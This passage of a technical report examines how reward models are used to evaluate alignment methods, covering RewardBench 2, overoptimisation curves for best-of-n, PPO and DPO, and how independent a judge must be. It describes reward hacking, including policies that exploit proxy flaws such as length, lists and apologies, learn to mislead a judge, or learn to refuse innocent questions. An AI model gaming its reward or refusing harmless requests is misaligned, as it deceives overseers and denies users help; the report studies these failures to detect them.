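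RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, of which about 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users. This lowers the risk that a reward model has seen them in training. The prompts fall into six groups, and each needed its own way of deciding what counts as a good answer:

- In factuality, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- In precise instruction following, a program checks a rule such as avoiding the letter u.
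- In mathematics, the most common answer among several models became the candidate solution, and the team then checked every example by hand.
- In safety, rubrics define when a model should refuse, and people verified the results.
- In focus, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question from the one the user asked.
- In ties, several answers are equally correct.

The average hides large differences between these groups. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions, where nearly all the other leading models scored below 60%. If an alignment method mainly makes a model better at following detailed instructions, many reward models will miss much of the improvement.

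The ties test matters for mean reward because a reward model may arbitrarily score some equally good answers above others. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model scores "red" above "green". A method that always answers "red" will then get a higher mean than one that alternates between the two, although neither method is better. Training on only one collection of preferences seems to make this worse. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on ties after training on one collection, 56.0 after training on another, and 87.6 after training on both.

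RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a reward model recognises correct answers, and Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided subjective preferences. This makes it a cleaner test, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a reward model agrees with people. However, they report a correlation of 0.89 across 17 reward models between scores on RewardBench 2 and accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes.

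That figure depends heavily on two very bad reward models, from a small group that the team had deliberately trained badly by reversing preference labels. Without those two, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is only about 0.34. The other 15 scored between 41 and 73 on RewardBench 2, but their accuracy on human votes stayed between 59.5% and 63.5%. Among reasonably competent reward models, a higher RewardBench 2 score doesn't seem to mean much better agreement with human voters.

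### Picking answers and training policies

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. They took prompts from seven other benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and sampled 16 answers to each from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tulu with only supervised fine-tuning. Each of 113 reward models then picked the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

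The link with PPO was much weaker. The team trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The average before this training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy's family and training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones that also matched | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
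| Five with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, with practically no effect on the result. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was the best of the 17 at picking answers but raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Razin and colleagues showed that how widely a reward model's scores vary on the policy's own answers also matters for training.

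The PPO result is weak evidence against using reward models as evaluators. An evaluator scores finished answers, which is closer to best-of-n than to training, so the 0.87 is more relevant. But best-of-n compares answers from a single model. A reward model that overrates Llama's style can still choose well among 16 answers from Tulu, and the bias would only show when it compares answers from the two families.

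Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and results in a setting where the truth is known. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then used each proxy for best-of-n and PPO and calculated

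share of the possible gain = (gold reward using the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward using the gold model itself − gold reward at the start)

Suppose the gold reward starts at 1 and reaches 3 when the gold model guides the policy, but only 2 when the proxy does. The proxy has then produced half of the possible gain. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies therefore tended to produce a larger share of the gain, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different shares.

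The type of prompt used to measure accuracy also mattered. A proxy's best-of-n results on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with its accuracy on mathematics, but at only 0.29 with its accuracy on chat. Testing proxies on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

These figures may be optimistic. All ten reward models share an architecture, and the experimenters made them differ by randomly reversing labels. Random label errors shouldn't systematically favour one style of answer, but the biases a reward model learns from real annotators or GPT-4 often do.

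### One score for readers who want different things

A reward model's input is normally a prompt and an answer, with no information about the reader. If two people prefer opposite answers, the model's ranking must contradict one of them, however well it was trained. Annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such differences. It uses 2,830 questions that people had asked about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the wishes on the list and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated how well the answers met the asker's wishes, giving between 4.84 and 4.93 out of 5 to those written to meet them and below 1.5 to those written to avoid them.

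Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subjects, 75.9%, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. Dedicated reward models got between 49% and 75%. None of the scorers saw any information about the person in this test. To explain why some still scored well above 50%, Ma and colleagues point to an overlap between personal wishes and general preferences.

Another likely reason is that the answers also differed in general quality. On the questions about society, checkers gave the chosen answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A reward model could get many pairs right just by scoring general quality, so its accuracy on pairs that differ only in matters of taste is probably lower than its benchmark accuracy.

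When Ma and colleagues added each person's earlier questions to the reward model's input, its accuracy fell. Accuracy recovered when a separate model first turned that history into a short list of what the person would probably want.

Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a good predictor of how useful a reward model is for best-of-n and PPO. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, better than those of two older personal benchmarks but based on only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to differ significantly from zero. The uncertainty comes from the number of reward models, so their response that each model's accuracy is based on around a thousand pairs per subject is true but doesn't address the problem.

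Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, are more pessimistic. They studied reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model influences each token as the language model writes:

score of a token = log probability under the language model + λ × reward

They introduced policy accuracy, the share of pairs in which this combined score is higher for the answer the user preferred. On a dataset of summaries, ordinary reward-model accuracy was only weakly correlated with policy accuracy, with a Kendall's tau between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on the size of the language model.

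They then tested whether the generated text improved. Their benchmark, Pref-LaMP, gives a model the abstract of a research paper and compares the title it writes with the one the author chose. Some reward models were about 20 points more accurate than others at telling the author's title from someone else's, yet with a 7-billion-parameter language model they led to titles with almost the same word overlap with the real one, 45.9 to 46.0 on a scale of 100. Simply showing the language model similar examples of the author's earlier work gave 48.9.

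This is a strong result about one use of reward models, but it applies only partly to evaluation. The reward models were tiny, at half a billion parameters on Pref-LaMP, and guiding half-written text differs from scoring a complete answer. A title can also be good without resembling the author's. More generally, accuracy on fixed pairs may not predict performance on the task at hand, and an evaluator can only find out by testing that task.

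### Treating reward models as metrics

Gehrmann argues that researchers should hold reward models to the standards that already exist for evaluation metrics. Machine translation researchers have long held their metrics to such standards. For example, the translation metric BLEURT went through a 2020 competition for metrics before other researchers tried it as a reward model. Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations cross between research on reward models and research on metrics.

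Two small experiments support the case for closer contact. The first used a benchmark where the task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on the difficult part of the benchmark. Accuracy is in per cent.

| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
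| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann emphasises that this small, old model did best overall on translations out of English, but it clearly leads only from English to Chinese. It is level with Aya from English to German and well behind on translations into English. The fairer conclusion is that a specialised metric can match or beat a much larger general model on some tasks, so one is worth including in the comparison.

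The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements about summaries. Gehrmann asked language models whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article. Their answers had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human judgements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was the highest. A much older model trained on SEAHORSE's judgements reached 0.59, but it learned from the same group of raters it was tested against, so some of its lead may reflect their habits. The experiment tested prompted language models, and a reward model that outputs a number might do better or worse.

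On SEAHORSE, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human label on 73.9% of summaries and GPT-5 on 70.2%. If their errors were unrelated, the two would agree with each other on about 60%. They agreed on 89%, so both contradicted the human label on roughly 22% of the summaries. Some of those labels may be wrong, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Still, when a paper scores its methods with two AI models, agreement between them adds little support for the results, because the models may well share the same mistakes.

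Gehrmann also sees limits to comparing the two fields. A metric usually measures one narrow quality with a standard definition, whereas a general reward model has to weigh many qualities at once, including when to refuse. The right balance depends on the organisation that deploys the model, so validation for one purpose doesn't automatically carry over to another.

### Checking the ranking against people

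To test directly whether reward models rank alignment methods as people do on UltraFeedback, HelpSteer or Orca prompts, researchers can have people compare the same methods on a sample of the same prompts. Frick and colleagues came close to this with their nine DPO models, but they used people's votes to assess how well the reward models worked for training. They didn't report whether the reward models' own scores would have ranked the nine models in the same order as the votes.

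A full check would take a considerable but manageable number of judgements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 617 comparisons without ties. Four methods make six pairs, so checking them all would need roughly 3,700 judgements. If the true win rates are closer to 60%, about 900 in total would be enough.

The evaluator should then check the two kinds of agreement separately for each pair of methods. In this hypothetical example, people compare methods A and B on 400 prompts.

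| | Reward model picks A | Reward model picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 132 | 88 | 220 |
| People prefer B | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 168 | 232 | 400 |

The reward model agrees with people on 276 of the 400 prompts, or 69%, which is a little better than the best result on the Chatbot Arena votes. But it gives A a win rate of 42%, while people give A 55%. It agrees with them on 80% of the prompts where they prefer B but only 60% of those where they prefer A. This 20-point difference is the warning sign that the overall accuracy doesn't show.

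An evaluator who knows about the bias can correct for it, but would gain little precision by doing so. If the reward model gave A 44% on another 2,000 prompts, adding back the 13 points would give 57%. That figure would be slightly less precise than the 55% that came directly from the people, because the correction is itself an estimate from 400 judgements. Even with the best possible weighting and unlimited extra prompts, this reward model would add only as much precision as about 80 more human judgements.

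A reward model is more useful when the check against human judgments finds no sign of bias and the evaluator has many similar comparisons to run, such as dozens of training settings for one method. The same sample of human judgments then supports all the comparisons, provided the new answers resemble the ones people judged. That resemblance is doubtful once a method has been trained to increase the reward model's score.

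## Do the scores stay reliable after a method has optimised for reward?

Researchers usually measure how well a reward model agrees with people on answers that weren't selected for high scores. PPO and best-of-n favour high-scoring answers, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can therefore give unreliable scores to a policy that has optimised for them.

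### Why choosing for score also selects errors

A score is the answer's true quality plus the reward model's error. Suppose that, among a policy's answers to one prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that lead is quality. Although errors average zero over all the policy's answers, the highest-scoring answer tends to have a large positive error.

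Errors of this kind exaggerate an improvement without reversing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that expected quality always rises with the score if the reward model's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise. But quality can fall if the highest scores go to bad answers. In a constructed example, 99% of a policy's answers have a score equal to their quality, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% have a flaw that the reward model scores highly, such as endless repetition, so their quality is −3 but their score is 6.

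| n | Chance that best-of-n picks a flawed answer | Mean score | Mean quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 47% | 4.1 | −0.2 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 92% | 5.8 | −2.6 | 4.55 |

The mean score rises down the whole table, while quality improves up to about n = 16 and then collapses. On random pairs of the policy's answers, this reward model would score the better one higher about 98% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the flaw. Flaws in real reward models can be just as simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

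The last column uses the standard formula for how far best-of-n moves from the original policy:

KL divergence of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n

An answer that outscores a share u of the policy's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as probable under best-of-n. The best answer becomes n times as probable, which gives the term log n (the natural logarithm). Averaging over the answers that best-of-n picks subtracts (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84.

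The formula assumes that answers never tie or repeat. When they do, it gives an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

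Measuring this effect carefully with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a policy for each proxy's score, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

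The proxy reward kept climbing as optimisation continued, while the gold reward rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early benefit, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α were 0.8 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would do best at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 16, but reaching that would take about 24 million samples per prompt. The number of samples needed therefore limits how far best-of-n can over-optimise in practice, a limit that PPO doesn't have.

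Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the curve than a fit to existing data would be. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because its gold reward started higher, but that reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

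PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar stage of optimisation. The two methods therefore can't be compared fairly at equal divergence, although runs of the same method can. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO's gold reward eventually reached a higher peak.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence during training. In these experiments, the penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but it didn't improve the gold reward at that divergence. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Still, reporting a KL penalty doesn't show that a method avoided overoptimisation, because readers can't tell from the penalty's size how far the policy moved.

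*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with much newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies trained with judges that scored answers directly eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. On ordinary answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge had agreed closely with the gold judge, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

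Changing the form of the reward doesn't remove the problem either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards based on written criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which trains no separate reward model. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same kind of preference pairs with different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven settings for how strongly training limited drift. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, and the models'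 win rate served as the gold reward.

Win rates for all three methods rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted them well. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none with the largest model.

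This happens because the training pairs don't determine how much probability the policy gives to answers outside them. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One annotator preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and C doesn't appear in the data. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives A and B 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even if C is nonsense. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so training can move probability to answers that no annotator saw.

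Length is one of the features that such training exploits. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well answer length alone explained the variation in DPO's implicit reward. It explained more of the variation in smaller models and when the limit on drift was tight. The researchers suggest that models with little capacity or a tight limit on drift rely on simple features of the preference data.

Adding a length penalty to DPO didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Length-controlled win rates have a similar limitation, because they correct only for length, not for any other features a method has exploited.

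These results make it hard to compare methods using a single checkpoint from each. If DPO's checkpoint is past its peak and PPO's is still improving, a table could put PPO ahead when an earlier DPO checkpoint would have won. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that overoptimisation occurs with reinforcement learning, DPO and inference-time selection, so it can affect nearly every row of such a table.

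### How much improvement the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain in gold reward ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. K gives the policy room to move towards better answers, and M provides information about which answers are better. Whichever is scarcer limits the improvement.

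The K part follows from a fairly short argument. If an answer's reward is normally distributed under the original policy with standard deviation σ, a policy that has moved by K satisfies, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Minimising the right-hand side over t gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). At K = 1.84, the gain can't exceed 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 reaches 1.77. The same bound applies to the proxy's own scores if they are roughly normal. A reported gain of three within-prompt standard deviations then requires a KL divergence of at least 4.5, so a large reward gain is a sign that the policy has moved a long way.

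M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. In the theory, a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, so only about 2pM of the compared answers help with that prompt. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of those answers has a reward at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

Aouad and colleagues tested the M part with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward reached when each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A log M curve explained almost as much, 99.0%, and the two were clearly distinguishable only for the larger proxies.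 When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit weakened but the pattern remained.

Under this law, true gains grow very slowly with data. UltraFeedback has about 32 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, but its ceiling would be only 17% higher if the labels were equally good. Doubling the gain from 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons. If the gain in proxy reward is much larger after a modest increase in data, the extra gain may well be error. Once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, letting it drift further can raise the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

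However, the formula doesn't give a safe value of K. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8, which is less than log M once a dataset has more than about 3,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the formula implies that more data beyond that point wouldn't help here, but the gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. The missing constants, including the unknown p, evidently matter. The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the benefit may come from greater variety.

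The gold reward in this study is itself a reward model, as it was in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The results show how far gains on a small proxy model carry over to a larger one, but people might disagree with both models. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done.

### How independent is the judge?

Gehrmann's rule that a training target can't also serve as the test leaves open how different the test has to be. Two reward models can share training labels or a base model, and each shared part can cause them to make the same mistakes.

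| Judge | Likely shared errors | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model used in training | All of them | The optimisation worked |
| Another reward model trained on the same data | The annotators' biases and the gaps in the data | The gain doesn't depend on the accidents of one training run |
| A reward model with other data but a related base model | Tastes inherited from the base model | Some evidence of better answers |
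| A judge with other data and an unrelated base model | Biases common to most judges | Fairly good evidence of better answers |

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured part of this scale. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each on the same preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. They then used one reward model to choose the best of n answers and the others to score the chosen answers. The table shows the rise in average score for the largest reward models, with the share of the original gain in brackets.

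| Task | Reward model that chose the answers | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 1.71 | 1.51 (89%) | 1.38 (81%) |

Changing only the pretraining random seed exposed errors that reward models with the same pretraining had missed. For the summaries, the shares were nearly the same at n = 2 as at n = 64, which suggests that the disagreements were more like noise than a flaw that comes to dominate as n grows.

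PPO moved the policies further and did more damage. In the dialogue task, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data judged the results. Relaxing the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 raised the judge's average score from 1.59 to 2.32 for policies trained with the largest reward models, but lowered it from 1.43 to −0.35 for those trained with the smallest. So a judge with the same training data can detect severe overoptimisation.

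A judge trained on the same preferences can also miss milder cases in which further drift makes the answers worse. Eisenstein and colleagues found more of these cases when they repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a general language model that had never seen the preference data. They conclude that judges trained on the same preferences can overestimate the improvement.

A second reward model trained on UltraFeedback is weak confirmation of a method that also learned from UltraFeedback. If GPT-4's labels overrated long, detailed answers, the first reward model would learn that bias, the policy would learn to produce such answers, and the second reward model would also score them too highly. Giving the second model a different architecture removes some accidental errors but leaves GPT-4's biases in place. The same problem applies to a policy trained on the dataset with DPO, even though that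 training uses no reward model.

Averaging several reward models doesn't solve this problem. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50% after PPO, although annotators had shown no preference for lists. Summaries became twice as long. Training the policy on the average of five reward models had the same effects, because all five gave higher scores to outputs with these features.

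*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that extra votes from related judges don't add much information. If the errors of five judges correlate at 0.6, averaging them cuts the error variance by only 32%, and adding more such judges could never cut it by more than 40%.

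Scoring with a separate reward model can change a conclusion. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) rescored methods for balancing helpfulness against harmlessness with reward models that none of them had trained on. Its own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead on both datasets, while a rival, RiC, fell far behind. On one dataset, policies that put most weight on harmlessness had learned to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out model gave them negative scores.

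Even scores from an unrelated judge aren't conclusive. Liu and colleagues found that some policies trained with reasoning judges had also learned to mislead GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

### One reward model, several rankings

*HelpSteer2* compares methods that all start from Llama 3 70B and mostly use the same reward model. Plain DPO used the human ratings directly. Iterative DPO continued from the DPO-trained model, using the reward model to pick the best and worst of ten new answers per prompt. PPO trained on the reward model's scores, and SteerLM 2.0 trained the model to produce answers with the requested attribute ratings. The supervised model used neither the ratings nor the reward model.

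| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 0.6025 | 1,514 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 30.70 | 41.8 | 0.6321 | 1,532 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 29.17 | 42.5 | 0.6328 | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.17 | 39.9 | 0.5629 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 29.93 | 39.1 | 0.5913 | 1,472 |

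A different method wins each of the three chat benchmarks. SteerLM 2.0 is first on MT-Bench and last on Arena Hard, while iterative DPO is first on Arena Hard and last on AlpacaEval. The NVIDIA team relates these differences to the prompts. MT-Bench has many instructions with several requirements, AlpacaEval has mostly simple requests, and more than half of Arena Hard consists of coding problems that need specialist knowledge.

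Some of the reordering is probably noise. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.4 points, and the Arena Hard scores have 95% intervals of roughly ±2.4. The MT-Bench scores also call for some caution, because the team used that benchmark to choose which checkpoints to keep. The safest conclusion is that no method was best overall, which a single mean reward would not have shown.

PPO's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.6025 to 0.5629 after only 64 training steps, although the reward gave more weight to correctness than to any other attribute. The team suspects that HelpSteer2 has too few multiple-choice questions, so PPO drifted in a direction that hurt performance on them. If so, the model may not have become less truthful in conversation, but it did get worse at multiple-choice questions, and the reward did not prevent this. The average response length barely changed, so checking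 for longer answers would not have revealed the problem.

### When the gains carry over

Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can safely use a proxy whose only error is a constant offset. Errors do harm when they favour the kinds of answers that optimisation makes more common. The paper also cites work on other possible patterns, including steady improvement and decline from the start.

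There is decent evidence that moderate optimisation helps. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the split-data experiment mentioned at the start of this report. The reward model used in training and the one held back for testing agreed closely at first, but the held-back model later gave lower scores. The paper acknowledges that shared blind spots could have made the scores look somewhat more reliable in the early stages than they were.

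HelpSteer2 provides a test with more independent judges. It used the original version of SteerLM, with a reward model trained on human ratings, to improve a weak supervised model trained on Open Assistant. The MT-Bench score, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 6.75 to 7.44, and Arena Hard rose from 9.8 to 19.2. Length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 13.94 to 20.87, and TruthfulQA rose from 0.5137 to 0.5713. Answers also became almost 50% longer, but length can't easily explain the gains on the last two tests. The starting model had a lot of room to improve, so a strong model might gain much less.

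People are the most relevant judges of whether DPO improved a model, and in Frick and colleagues' experiment, voters rated only five of the nine trained models above the starting model. The size of the reward model did not predict these ratings. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy rated 1,204, while the 20-billion-parameter version produced one rated 1,173, slightly below the starting model.

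On this evidence, a higher reward score probably reflects better answers if the policy has changed only a little and an independent judge also rates the answers as better. The size of the improvement is less certain, because even the mild selection in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests inflated the measured gain.

### Reporting drift, length and a held-out score

A paper that compares optimised policies should report each one's KL divergence from the reference policy, preferably at several checkpoints. If the reward comes from a held-out judge, plotting it against divergence shows whether a method is still improving or has passed its peak. The training reward model's curve will usually keep rising even after that peak. Each method needs its own curve because PPO and best-of-n use divergence so differently.

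Average answer length belongs in the same table, as it does beside win rates. If length increases a lot, it is worth reading some of the answers and checking whether the improvement remains among answers of similar length. The table could also include the share of answers with lists, apologies or refusals, which is just as easy to calculate.

The held-out judge should be trained on different labels and, if possible, built on an unrelated base model. HelpSteer2's human ratings are one source of such labels for policies trained on UltraFeedback. In the hypothetical result below, each judge's scores are in units of its own within-prompt standard deviation for the reference policy.

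| | Gain by training reward model | Gain by held-out judge | KL divergence | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2.4 | 0.6 | 14 | +70% |
| Method B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4 | +5% |

Method A scores far higher than method B on the training reward model, but only a quarter of A's gain appears in the held-out judge's scores, compared with more than two thirds of B's. Method B is probably better, though an earlier checkpoint of A might do better than the one shown.

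The held-out judge stays independent only if nobody uses it to make decisions. If researchers try twenty checkpoints and keep the one it scores highest, they are doing a small best-of-20 selection, which favours checkpoints that the judge overrates. They should choose the checkpoint with one judge and report the score from another.
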